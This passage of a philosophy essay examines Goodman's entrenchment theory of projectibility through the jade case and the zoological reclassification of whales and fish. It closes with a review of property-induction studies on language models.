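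Overhypotheses partly explain why a sensible person would stop after one or two such failures. The collector now knows that jade is mixed in composition and in density. This supports the overhypothesis that jade is mixed in every property that depends on composition, which counts against the claim about refraction before anyone tests it. So Goodman's theory can give him a reason to distrust "jade" for a range of predictions, but it has no step at which the predicate itself loses standing.

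This reply works because the second overhypothesis mentions composition. A collector who thought only in terms of colour and origin would have no particular reason to expect refraction to follow the same pattern as density. He needs some idea of what makes a stone dense or refractive, which he can't get by counting past projections.

### Kim on why jade fails

Philosophers of mind know jade from Jaegwon Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), which uses the example "jade is green" (a simplification, since jade comes in other colours too). Suppose people have observed millions of pieces of green jade, then discover from the records that every piece was jadeite. Kim thinks they should no longer regard "jade is green" as well confirmed, because they have strong evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. Yet every piece was a positive case of "jade is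 green", so positive cases do not confirm this generalization in the normal way. Kim concludes that jade is not projectible, because it is a disjunction ("jadeite or nephrite") of two kinds that have too little in common.

He supports this with a general argument about disjunctions. If they were projectible, evidence would be too easy to get. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the argument with a medical case. Suppose 50,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it has helped them all. Each of them also "has arthritis or lupus", so each is a positive case of "ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus". That generalization implies that ibuprofen helps everyone with lupus. If the 50,000 cases confirmed it well, they would also be evidence about lupus, although the study included no information about lupus.

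Kim accepts the objection that any class can be described as a disjunction. Every emerald is either African or non-African, for example, and this does not weaken the generalization "all emeralds are green." He answers that a disjunction causes trouble only when its two parts are too dissimilar for observations of one to support conclusions about the other. He also suggests defining "heterogeneous" kinds as those whose disjunction is not itself a kind, but that would make the explanation circular. His appeal to chemistry is more convincing. A mineral's microscopic structure determines many of its other properties, so a difference in structure, unlike a difference in where emeralds were found, is a reason to expect further differences.

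The arthritis case also shows that the fault in Goodman's rule is wider than the charge of conservatism suggests. "Has arthritis or lupus" is not an entrenched predicate, since few people have ever predicted anything with it. But the hypothesis about both diseases does not conflict with the one about arthritis alone, so the rule will not reject the wider hypothesis in favour of the narrower one. The rule might reject the wider hypothesis if independent evidence about lupus supported a well-entrenched rival, but Block's example includes no such evidence. The rule therefore does not generally prevent us from generalizing too widely, whether the wide predicate is old or new. An old predicate can make the error harder to notice. Anyone can see that "arthritis or lupus" joins two things and ask whether the study covered both, but "jade" is a single word, and nobody in 1840 had a reason to ask.

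Kim's conclusion seems too strong in one respect. He describes projectibility as the power of positive cases to raise our confidence that the next one will be positive too. If millions of pieces of jade have all turned out to be jadeite, the next piece from the same mines and dealers will probably be jadeite, and therefore probably green. These observations are evidence about that next piece, but they are not evidence about jade from a new source, and they do not support the claim about all jade. The failure is partly one of sampling, and even someone who knows no chemistry can reduce it by looking for jade in more places.

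Block distinguishes a generalization's projectibility relative to what a person knows from its objective projectibility, which depends on how far the evidence supports the prediction, whether or not anyone is aware of it. The collector of 1840 had never heard of a second mineral, so he may have been justified in believing Wide, but his stones gave no objective support to any claim about nephrite. Kim's argument depends on the objective notion. Goodman's rule is based on the cases people have examined and the words they have used, so at best it describes projectibility relative to what people know.

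### Pain, money and Fodor's reply

Kim's real target was psychology. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam had argued that pain can have different physical bases in different creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in two premises: every mental kind can be realized by distinct physical kinds, and a mental kind that can be realized in this way is not identical to any one of them. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended this into an argument that psychology and the other "special sciences" do not reduce to physics. He held that a disjunction of very different physical states is not a proper kind and cannot appear in a law.

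Kim accepted the point about disjunctions and used it against Fodor. If the disjunction of physical states that underlie pain in humans, reptiles and imaginary Martians is unprojectible, then pain, which occurs exactly when one of those states does, should be unprojectible too. Suppose psychologists have confirmed in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. This generalization holds because of how human brains work. Martian brains work differently, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect the same of Martians. In Kim's view, there is no science of jade, only one of jadeite and one of nephrite, and psychology will likewise divide into a science for each kind of creature.

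Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences*, replied that whether there are laws about pain, and whether pain has varied physical bases if there are, depends on the world and can't be settled in advance. He took the existence of the special sciences as evidence of reliable large-scale regularities, and thought the mechanisms behind them are typically very varied. He admitted that he didn't know why such regularities should exist. Loewer (2009) quotes the central passages in *Why is there anything except physics?*

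One of Fodor's examples was Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value but one contains more valuable material, people hoard that one and spend the other, so the more valuable kind drops out of circulation. Money can be metal, paper or an entry in a computer, which makes it physically far more varied than jade, yet economists can generalize about it.

Loewer doubts that Fodor's picture is coherent, at least if it means that the laws of economics are something beyond the laws of physics. He prefers the view that physics fixes all the regularities, and that the special sciences pick out some of them in their own vocabulary. On either view, I think money shows better than jade how little follows from physical variety alone. People treat different forms of money alike in exchange, so a prediction about spending can carry over from coins to banknotes, even though a prediction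 about density cannot. Kim's question about the Martians is still a good one, because nobody has shown that the causes of their anxiety would resemble ours.

### Was jade retired?

Whether people gave up jade as a category at all is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) says that many people might mistakenly suppose jade is a natural kind of mineral, when the name covers two minerals. But jewellers and museums still use the name for both.

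Joseph LaPorte discussed the case at length in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), arguing that everyday words for kinds have an open meaning. Before anyone knew of a second mineral, the use of "jade" did not settle whether the word applied to a stone that looked and carved like jade but had a different composition. Speakers later made the word more precise by letting it cover both minerals, but they could have restricted it to one without misusing it. On this view, the discovery of the second mineral did not show that earlier speakers had been wrong about what jade was.

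This is a problem for Goodman, who assigned entrenchment to classes of things and not to words. If it was unsettled whether "jade" covered both minerals, it is also unsettled whether the old projections entrenched the class of one mineral or the class of both. If they entrenched only the class of one, the combined class had not been projected before, and the long record it appeared to have belonged to the single-mineral class.

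In *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, Longy (2018) rejects LaPorte's account and argues that jade is still a natural kind. Longy separates scientific natural kinds, such as jadeite, from common ones, such as jade, arguing that no single notion of natural kind can meet all the demands philosophers make of it. The case for jade rests partly on thought experiments about how people use the word. If "jade" were just short for a list of visible features, it would automatically apply to any new material that had them, but speakers would probably hesitate to call such a material jade. Longy also argues that the category is useful in many inferences and explanations.

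That last claim matters most for projection, but it needs care because nearly every category supports a few predictions. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, quotes P. D. Magnus's remark that both varieties of jade are fairly hard, inedible and suitable for stone tools. Most rocks are inedible, so that property barely distinguishes jade. Toughness is a better example. A carver who has cut jade into a thin-walled bowl without shattering it can reasonably expect the same of the next piece, whichever mineral it is, but could not expect it of most other stones. Valero concludes that a kind's naturalness is just its projectibility, and that both come in degrees.

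Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, makes this more exact by treating projectibility as a relation between two predicates. We can infer from "is an emerald" to "is green", but not to "is oval". A predicate is more projectible when it supports more such inferences and when they are more reliable. He argues that causation makes them reliable. A natural kind has some core properties that cause many others, as the structure of gold atoms helps to cause gold's density and melting point.

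On this account, "jade" is projectible relative to "tough" and not relative to "has a density near 3.3". Interlocking crystals make both minerals tough, but their densities differ because the minerals differ in composition and in how closely their atoms pack. "Jadeite" is projectible relative to both predicates and to many more, which is why mineralogists prefer it. They stopped using "jade" to predict density and refraction, while carvers had no reason to stop using it for predictions about carving.

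## Fish and whales: categories that evolutionary theory replaced

Zoologists have regrouped animals on a far larger scale than mineralogists regrouped green stones. They moved whales out of the fish in the eighteenth century and broke up the pachyderms in the nineteenth. In the twentieth, many of them stopped treating "fish" as a proper group. Evolutionary theory came too late to cause the first change, and the second had begun without it, although the theory is usually given as the explanation for all three.

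### How naturalists grouped animals

Many early groupings followed habitat, with birds in the air, fish in the water and beasts on land. Others followed rank, and many eighteenth-century naturalists still believed in a ladder of nature, with worms below fish, fish below four-footed beasts, and humans above them all. Form mattered too, and like habitat it placed whales with fish, since whales have fins and no visible hind legs. Aristotle had noticed that dolphins breathe air and suckle their young, but most people went on calling them fish.

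The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus listed whales among the fish in the first edition of his *System of Nature* in 1735. In the tenth edition, in 1758, he moved them to a class with a new name, Mammalia, because they have warm blood and lungs and feed their young on milk. Common ancestry was not among his reasons. According to Hacking (2007) in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight*, Linnaeus had written in 1751 that all genera, or groups of similar species, had been natural since the beginning of time.

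His contemporaries disagreed about what made a group natural, or whether any group was. The Comte de Buffon held that nature contains only individuals. Linnaeus classified plants by their sexual organs, but Michel Adanson called that choice artificial and proposed comparing plants in 65 respects. He took a group to be more natural when its members were alike in more of these respects.

Charles Darwin's answer in 1859 was that "all true classification is genealogical", and that naturalists had been looking for common descent without knowing it. Resemblance was no longer what made two animals belong together, but evidence that they shared an ancestor. Such evidence can mislead. A tuna and a dolphin have similar outlines because water resists both bodies in the same way, so anyone classifying by descent should discount the likeness. Hacking adds that Darwin's answer left open what the true family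 tree is, and biologists still argue about that.

### The end of the pachyderms

The French anatomist Georges Cuvier put the hoofed mammals that do not chew the cud into one order, the pachyderms or "thick-skinned" animals. It included elephants, rhinoceroses, hippopotamuses, pigs and horses. Zoologists no longer recognise this group. The closest living relatives of rhinoceroses are tapirs and horses, those of elephants are manatees and hyraxes, and those of hippopotamuses are whales. The most recent ancestor that an elephant shares with a hippopotamus is also an ancestor of bats and humans. Any branch of the family tree that contains all of Cuvier's pachyderms therefore also contains many other mammals.

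Zoologists had begun to break up the order before Darwin published. In 1848 the English anatomist Richard Owen divided hoofed mammals by whether they have an odd or even number of toes on their hind feet. This put rhinoceroses with horses, and pigs and hippopotamuses with cattle. Darwin then cited Owen's fossils, which narrowed the gap between pigs and camels, as evidence for common descent. The regrouping therefore initially supported evolutionary theory rather than following from it.

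"Pachyderm" did support some predictions. Very large animals have little skin for their weight and so lose heat slowly, and many of them have little hair. But an animal's weight predicts these traits better than membership in Cuvier's order does, and the structure of its feet better predicts the rest of its skeleton. Once zoologists had these alternatives, "pachyderm" was the best available predicate for few predictions, which is probably why they dropped the order outright but only narrowed "fish".

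### The salmon, the lungfish and the cow

Lungfish have both gills and lungs, and the naturalists who first described them, in the 1830s, could not agree whether they were fish or reptiles. Biologists now think that lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon. Lungfish and cows last shared an ancestor more than 400 million years ago, and the last ancestor they both share with salmon lived even earlier. Lungfish, coelacanths and all four-limbed vertebrates, including cows, form a single branch that excludes salmon. Its members are called lobe-fins, after the fleshy fins of the early ones.

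Suppose a physiologist finds a previously unknown protein in the blood of a lungfish and wants to know where else to look for it. Two generalizations fit this one observation:

> **Only fish:** Every animal with the protein is a fish.
>
> **Only lobe-fins:** Every animal with the protein is a lobe-fin.

The first implies that cows lack the protein, and the second implies that salmon lack it. If either animal has it, only one of the hypotheses is true of that animal, so the two conflict in Goodman's sense. People have made predictions about fish for thousands of years, but few people outside zoology have made any about lobe-fins. "Only fish" therefore overrides the other hypothesis, and a physiologist who follows the rule will test the salmon.

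Reasoning from descent gives different advice. Assume that the protein arose once and that no line of animals later lost it. Then there are three possibilities:

| When the protein arose | Salmon | Lungfish | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the salmon's line split off | yes | yes | yes |
| After that, but before the lungfish and cow lines separated | no | yes | yes |
| Later, in the lungfish's line | no | yes | no |

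The cow is at least as likely as the salmon to have the protein, because no row shows the salmon with it and the cow without it. How much more likely depends on the middle row, which covers perhaps ten or twenty million years. The lungfish's own line has had more than 400 million years to acquire new traits, so most newly found traits of the lungfish are likely to be either old enough for all three animals to share or peculiar to lungfish. Descent therefore makes the cow only slightly more likely than the salmon to have the protein, and the physiologist should also test a shark, whose line split off before the other three separated. If the shark has the protein, the first row is probably the right one.

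The assumption that no line lost the trait often fails, because the cow's ancestors left the water. Known traits of the Australian lungfish divide accordingly:

| Trait of the lungfish | Salmon | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| Gills in the adult | yes | no |
| Eggs laid in water | yes | no |
| Body temperature that follows the surroundings | yes | no |
| A single bone joining the front fin or leg to the shoulder | no | yes |
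| A separate vein from the lungs to the heart | no | yes |

"Fish" correctly predicts the first three traits, and "lobe-fin" correctly predicts the last two. A common ancestor of all three animals had the first three, which the cow's line later lost or replaced. "Fish" predicts them because it groups the vertebrates that stayed in the water and kept the traits they needed there. A vet treating a lungfish for gill parasites would therefore learn more from research on salmon than from research on cows.

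The older category of fish, which included whales, is a worse guide to an animal's traits than the modern one, which excludes them, because whales have no gills, lay no eggs and keep a steady body temperature. The older category still helps predict body shape and some effects of living and feeding in the sea. Mercury accumulates in large marine predators, so a food inspector who finds high levels in swordfish has good reason to check pilot whale meat before beef. This inference depends on what the animals eat, and it would fail for whales that eat krill.

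### What removed whales and then fish

Linnaeus moved whales from the fish to the mammals for anatomical reasons. Whales share lungs, milk and warm blood with cattle and seals, and the same traits go together in hundreds of other species. Anyone who projected a further internal trait to whales was usually right if they projected it from land mammals and usually wrong if they projected it from cod. Naturalists could discover this by dissection, whatever they believed about the origin of species.

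The philosopher Tom Burke compares the confusion about "whale", "fish" and "mammal" to grue, and asks how we can be sure that science and common sense contain no subtler predicates of the same kind. The comparison is a useful warning, but it makes the whale case look harder than it was. Green and grue agree on every emerald that anyone can examine before *t*, whereas a naturalist in 1700 could have cut open a porpoise and found that "fish" was a poor guide to its internal anatomy.

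Darwin wanted groups to be genealogical, and many of his successors thought "fish" qualified because all fish share a common ancestor. In the 1950s and 1960s the German entomologist Willi Hennig argued for the stricter rule that a proper group must contain an ancestor and *all* its descendants. Any group that meets this rule and contains both the salmon and the lungfish also contains the cow, so either cows are fish or "fish" is not a proper group. The palaeontologist Beverly Halstead objected to this method in *Nature* in 1978, and seven colleagues replied the next year under the title *The salmon, the lungfish and the cow*. Hennig's rule also disqualifies "reptile", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of a group that biologists no longer consider natural. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but the traditional group includes crocodiles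 and lizards and leaves out birds.

Halstead and his opponents could have agreed on the whole family tree and still disagreed about "fish", because they disagreed about what a classification is for. Evolutionary theory made Hennig's rule possible, but biologists could accept the theory without adopting the rule.

The word "fish" has a history separate from that of the zoological category. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the law required inspection of fish oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but the jury decided that whale oil was fish oil. The verdict didn't require any zoological prediction, because the case concerned what the legislature had meant.

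### Success and background theory

Philosophers who reject Goodman's account of projectibility usually replace habit with something that could have justified these changes. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) begins with people's "innate flair" for sorting things by similarity, but is mostly about how science moves beyond that ability. Quine describes the stages in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012). The inborn sense of similarity changes as a person grows up, and later gives way to standards that depend on scientific theory. In the final stage, things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine". One of his examples is that whales are no longer classified as fish. Another is the marsupial mouse, which looks like an ordinary mouse but is more similar to a kangaroo by theoretical standards. He suggested that zoologists could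 measure similarity by how recent and how numerous two animals' common ancestors are.

Quine kept a place for entrenchment. In his account, a growing theory suggests a new grouping, people try making predictions with it, and the grouping becomes entrenched if the predictions succeed. Quine treats this as a second-order induction, because people generalize about which groupings have served them well in earlier inductions. Goodman's theory counts how often a grouping has been projected, and Quine adds that success explains why the count grows. His account fits the case of whales well, but it still faces the problem of induction, since expecting a grouping's past success to continue is another induction. Once zoologists can measure similarity by ancestry, Quine's account replaces entrenchment with that measure, and they need neither the inborn sense of similarity nor the record of past projections.

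Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, goes further, holding that background theory decides which predicates scientists may project and that scientists revise their definitions of kinds as their theories improve. His argument starts from a difficulty in John Locke. Suppose every observed sample of a substance has a certain power because of its hidden structure. We can reasonably expect other samples to have that power only if we have reason to think they share the structure. If people draw the boundaries of substances arbitrarily, we never have that reason.

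The same argument applies to the lungfish. A physiologist who finds a new protein in one lungfish can infer something about cows only if whatever produces the protein is likely to be present in cows, and the theory of descent gives a reason to think it might be. For body shape, the relevant theory is about moving through water, and it supports using the category "fish", even with whales included. Boyd's account can therefore explain why each grouping succeeds with different traits. The explanation doesn't depend on the number of past projections, so it replaces entrenchment. At most, a long record of projection suggests a common cause worth looking for.

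In Boyd's account, a biological kind need not have a strict definition. Boyd defines it by a cluster of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that keep them together, so an individual can lack some of the properties and still belong. Hacking (1991) found many merits in this idea but, Boyd reports, also objected that people, not nature, put things into groups held together by family resemblance. The whale case seems to favour Boyd, since lungs, milk and warm blood occur together in mammals whether or not anyone groups the animals that have them.

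Linnaeus is harder for Boyd to explain, because he reclassified whales correctly while believing that genera had existed since the beginning of time. In other work, Boyd raises the general problem as an objection to realism: many important advances seem to have rested on deeply mistaken background theories. One can reply that Linnaeus was right about what mattered, that an animal's internal organs are a better guide to its other traits than its outline is. But this belief was a generalization about past comparisons, closer to Quine's second-order induction than to a theory of hidden causes. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) offers a version of Boyd's view that requires only a stable cluster of properties and drops the requirement of a causal mechanism. This version fits the case better, since Linnaeus had evidence of stability but didn't know the mechanism.

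Letting science choose the predicates also risks circularity. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, points out that science is itself inductive, so it seems to need projectible predicates before it can identify them. He answers that the case for trusting scientific kinds comes from philosophical arguments for realism, not from scientific method, but admits that this answer fails if those arguments also depend on induction. The circularity would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to defeat "grue" this way, but a naturalist choosing between cod and cattle as a model for whales can accept it, because both sides already share nearly all of their other predicates.

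### When a whole taxonomy changes

In his late essays, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn treated scientific revolutions as changes of taxonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to him the rule that if two kinds share any member, one must contain the other. "Mammal" and the old "fish" break this rule because both include whales and neither contains the other. "Fish" and "lobe-fin" break it in the same way, since both include lungfish. Zoologists who accept the rule cannot add the new kind without redrawing either it or the old one.

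In Goodman's theory, only hypotheses conflict, and the claims about the density of jade and of jadeite did not. Under Kuhn's rule, the categories themselves compete, so adopting one is a reason to give up another. The rule doesn't determine which one should go. For that, Kuhn appealed to values that scientists share, such as accuracy and fruitfulness, and he thought competent people could weigh them differently. His account therefore supplements entrenchment by explaining why many established predicates may lose their standing together, but it leaves the choice of successors to other considerations.

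The rule is also too strict if it covers more than one purpose at a time. John Dupré argues that common sense and the sciences sort the same organisms into groups that cut across one another, and that many of these groupings are equally legitimate. Gardeners call the calla a lily, although botanists do not put it in the lily genus. A marine ecologist can use "fish" to predict what lives near a reef and "lobe-fin" to predict the bones in a fin, so long as nobody claims that both belong in a single hierarchy.

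Hacking's view is close to this one and is also the closest to Goodman's. In a 1993 essay on Kuhn, he proposed that the individual things in the world stay the same through a revolution while the kinds that scientists work with change. On this view, the whales that Linnaeus classified in 1735 and 1758 were the same animals, placed in different kinds. Hacking (2007) denies that there is any such thing as the class of natural kinds. He sides with Goodman, who in 1978 preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds and described them as "habitual or traditional or devised for a new purpose". Hacking thinks this description is too narrow, because a fact about nature may make a kind relevant. For example, anatomy made "mammal" relevant to Linnaeus, and descent made "lobe-fin" relevant to Hennig's followers. Like Goodman, Hacking declines to give one general test, but he adds reasons that vary with the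 subject.

### Can Goodman account for the whales?

Goodman approved of the biologists' narrower use of "fish", and his account of how people adjust rules and cases to each other seems to allow for it. "All fish breathe through gills" and "whales are fish" cannot both be true, so naturalists had to give up one, and they gave up the second.

But naturalists did the opposite with the lungfish. "No fish has lungs" conflicted with "lungfish are fish", and they kept the animal among the fish and gave up the generalization. Goodman's procedure permits both decisions, but it doesn't explain why naturalists treated the two cases differently. The obvious explanation is that whales differed from fish in many traits that they shared with land mammals, while the lungfish had lungs but also had gills, scales and fins. That explanation requires considering how many traits occur together, as Adanson did,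 and not only how often people have used a word.

Goodman can also reply that the new predicates were not as new as they looked. People had made predictions with "has lungs" and "suckles its young" long before 1758. Breeders had generalized for centuries about the offspring of one bull or one line of dogs, so "class of things descended from a single ancestor" is a well-entrenched parent predicate for "lobe-fin". But people have made predictions with "fish" for so much longer that the entrenchment "lobe-fin" inherits from its parent predicate cannot make up the difference. A physiologist who followed Goodman's rule would still base predictions on the salmon.

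Overhypotheses help more. The single shoulder bone and the lung vein support the overhypothesis that lungfish share internal traits with cows, and not with salmon, when those traits don't depend on living in water. If the new protein is such a trait, the overhypothesis makes "Only fish" less credible. So Goodman's theory can yield the better prediction if someone has already separated the traits that depend on living in water from those that don't. This requires knowing what gills and bones do, which is the kind of background theory Boyd has in mind.

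Khalidi writes that scientists keep revising their categories until they match real divisions in nature. Goodman could not put it that way, since he thought categories become right by becoming entrenched. He could point out that by 1858 zoologists had been projecting "mammal", with whales included, for a hundred years, so it had become well entrenched. That answers the charge that his theory makes old categories permanent, but it doesn't explain why zoologists began to count whales as mammals. In 1758 nearly all past projections had used the older grouping, so a naturalist who relied on that record alone would have left whales with the fish.

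## Property induction: do language models generalize along human categories?

A naturalist who doubted that whales were fish could dissect one, but a language model has to rely on what people have written, which includes the old groupings as well as the arguments against them. Property induction, a task from psychology, can show which groupings a learner uses. The experimenter says that some things have a property and asks which other things share it. A typical item says that robins have sesamoid bones, then asks about sparrows and about bats. People extend the property more readily to sparrows than to bats. Experimenters deliberately choose properties that few people know about, such as sesamoid bones, so that the answer has to come from how people group the animals.

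### What the items measure

In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Osherson and his colleagues described thirteen regularities in how people generalize properties across categories. In the similarity effect, people extend a property of robins to sparrows more readily than to geese. In the typicality effect, they find "robins have it, so all birds do" stronger than the same argument from penguins. In the diversity effect, they judge that hippos and hamsters together support a conclusion about all mammals better than hippos and rhinos do.

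Osherson's group explained these effects with the similarity-coverage model, which Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, set out as a formula. Suppose there are only four kinds of bird, with these invented similarities:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Goose | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
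| Penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model measures how well a set of examples covers a category by taking each member's similarity to the example most like it and averaging the results. Robins score 0.63 for coverage of birds and penguins score 0.48, which is the typicality effect. Robins and penguins together score 0.85, compared with 0.65 for robins and sparrows, which is the diversity effect. For a conclusion about one kind of bird, the model averages coverage with that bird's similarity to the example most like it. The argument from robins to sparrows scores 0.76, and the one from robins to geese scores 0.51.

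The category's only role in this calculation is to set what to average over, which is the smallest category that contains everything the argument mentions. An extra example can therefore weaken an argument, an effect psychologists call non-monotonicity. If flies have a property, bees may well have it too. But if flies and orangutans have it, the relevant category widens from insects to animals, which the two examples cover badly, and the argument about bees gets weaker.

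The diversity effect is the one that would have helped the jade collector, whose fifty stones all came from Burma. Goodman's rule gave him no reason to examine jade from other places.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Han and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven of the regularities. They built 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked the models which argument in each pair was stronger. For comparison, 110 people judged 66 pairs each.

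GPT-4 agreed with people about similarity and typicality in all three domains. Like them, it preferred narrower conclusions to broader ones. GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its answers depended heavily on which argument came first. GPT-4 may have done slightly less well than these results suggest, because the researchers tried four prompts and reported the one that worked best. For most of the effects, they had also picked the pairs of arguments on which the similarity-coverage model predicted the largest difference.

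Surprisingly, the human participants showed no general preference for diverse examples, and on some sets of items they preferred the less diverse ones. GPT-4 did prefer diverse examples when the conclusion was about all mammals or all birds, which is closer to good scientific practice. Han and colleagues suspect that people lose this preference when they have to judge many varied items quickly.

GPT-4 failed most clearly on items like the one about flies and orangutans. It preferred the argument with the extra example in all three domains. In its written reasoning, it often treated more examples as automatically better. People preferred the shorter argument for birds and vehicles, and showed no clear preference for mammals. They may assume that whoever supplies the examples is trying to be helpful, and would not mention orangutans if the property belonged only to insects.

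In a second experiment, 610 people and GPT-4 rated a total of 1,168 single arguments. When the conclusion concerned one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings followed people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model did, even though that model used human similarity ratings. But when the argument went from one kind of mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings were unrelated to people's. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's later training, which rewarded answers that human raters liked, had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts.

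Both models are now several generations old, so current systems may not fail in the same ways. The agreement on similarity and typicality is more likely to have lasted, because smaller models have since shown related effects.

### Membership and resemblance

A model might extend a property from birds to robins because robins are birds, or because the two seem alike. In 2022 Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger trained models to judge whether statements about properties were true, and found that the models' later inferences followed taxonomic relations. This did not settle whether the models relied on category membership or similarity, because members of a category usually resemble one another.

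Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) separated category membership from similarity in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked models questions of the form "given that birds are daxable, is it true that bees are daxable?" "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models could not retrieve a memorized answer. Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members, and the other half did not. Both halves included similar and dissimilar pairs. For example, bees are more similar to the average bird than penguins are, according to a measure fitted to people's judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out.

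Four open models with two to nine billion parameters gave the taxonomically correct answer for 79 to 85 percent of these pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their confidence in "yes" also rose with resemblance, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.68. On average, the models still said "yes" for atypical members, and only Llama 3 leaned towards "yes" for outsiders that looked like members.

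The researchers then looked inside the models for the activity that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They copied that activity from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The answer did in at least 80 percent of cases on an ordinary mix of pairs, but in only 63 to 67 percent when membership and resemblance conflicted. So the models did not store membership separately from resemblance. The drop was much smaller when the researchers measured similarity from text instead, which leaves some doubt about how much the models mix the two.

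People also use both category membership and resemblance. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people project a property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. He did not test animals outside the category, such as bees, and Rodriguez and colleagues collected no human answers, so these studies don't show whether the models weigh membership against resemblance as people do.

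The wording of a statement about a category also affects how far people and some models generalize from it. Children from about four years old are most willing to assume a new bear has a property after hearing that "all bears" have it, less willing after "bears", and least willing after "some bears". *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated this experiment on models that take both images and text, first checking that they could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some". At least two of the ten models passed, and those two followed the human order. The "bears" wording is the most interesting for learned human categories because field guides and textbooks mostly write "bears hibernate" and leave out the exceptions.

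### Where the groupings come from

Results with real animals don't show how much of the grouping comes from the text and how much from the way models learn. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources by adding an invented taxonomy to the training text of open models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families.

The taxonomy divided eight made-up things into two groups of four, and each group into two pairs. Things on the same branch shared made-up properties, and things on a smaller branch shared more of them. For 5,000 training steps, 4 of the 32 passages in each batch stated these facts, and the rest were ordinary text. Another property appeared with only one of the eight things. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to that property for the thing's partner, and compared it with the probability of properties that the text had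 given to more distant things.

The models projected the property to the partner more strongly. When the researchers took the shared properties out of the text, the difference disappeared. They also invented new words and assigned them to new places in the tree for each of three runs, so the words themselves can't explain the grouping. Under the same training procedure, the models' generalizations changed when the text changed.

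This result counts against the view that a model simply takes over entrenchment in Goodman's sense. The added sentences did not name the groups, and nobody had ever used the groups to make a prediction. The models projected along these groups because their members shared other properties. That is closer to Slater's stable clusters of properties than to a count of past projections. If natural text works the same way, how a model generalizes about whales depends more on how often writers mention their milk and lungs, compared with their fins and the ships that hunted them, than on how many people once called them fish.

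The same researchers also tried to replace one taxonomy with another. After training a model on the first, they trained it further on text that grouped the same eight names differently. The old grouping gradually stopped guiding the model's answers, but the new one never influenced them as strongly as it did in a model that had not learned the old one. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to interference from the old grouping. This is the closest experimental counterpart to the conservatism objection. It supports a weak version, in which an old category hinders a new one but doesn't prevent the model from learning it. However, ordinary pretraining usually mixes texts from before and after a change of classification, while these models saw all of the old taxonomy first.

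These results may also not hold for the largest models. Among models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the bigger ones tended to project less along the taxonomy when given the same amount of added text. The researchers think the bigger models memorised the separate facts quickly, which left less pressure to learn the groups.

### Comparing whole systems of categories

Property induction tests one inference at a time, whereas *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared entire systems of categories. It used 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds, from psychological studies of the 1970s. The researchers took each item's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model, from more than 40 models. They sorted the embeddings into clusters with a standard algorithm and measured how well the clusters matched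 the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Much older methods, which represent each word using the words near it, did about as well as modern models. Broad everyday categories are therefore easy to recover from how people use words, and a model doesn't need much reasoning ability to learn them.

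The match was much worse within categories. People rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, but the distances between embeddings correlated only weakly with such ratings, below 0.2 for most models. The contrast with GPT-4's good performance on typicality is probably due to the method of measurement. When Han and colleagues asked a model for similarity ratings, its answers fitted people's ratings much better than similarities calculated from embeddings did. Shani and colleagues could not test GPT-4 or any other closed model, since their method needs access to the embeddings. Their result therefore shows that typicality is hard to recover from distances between embeddings, but it is weaker evidence about how a model would answer a question about typicality.

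Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the concepts models form from a prompt predict people's judgments and resemble patterns of activity in the human brain. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025), two models that describe images preferred middle-level names, as people do when they say "dog" instead of "animal" or "poodle". *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human ratings of 4,442 words well on dimensions such as emotion, but less well on those that depend on the senses or on movement. A model trained on text might therefore learn the mineralogist's category of jade better than the carver's, which depends on how the stone behaves under a tool, though nobody seems to have tested this.

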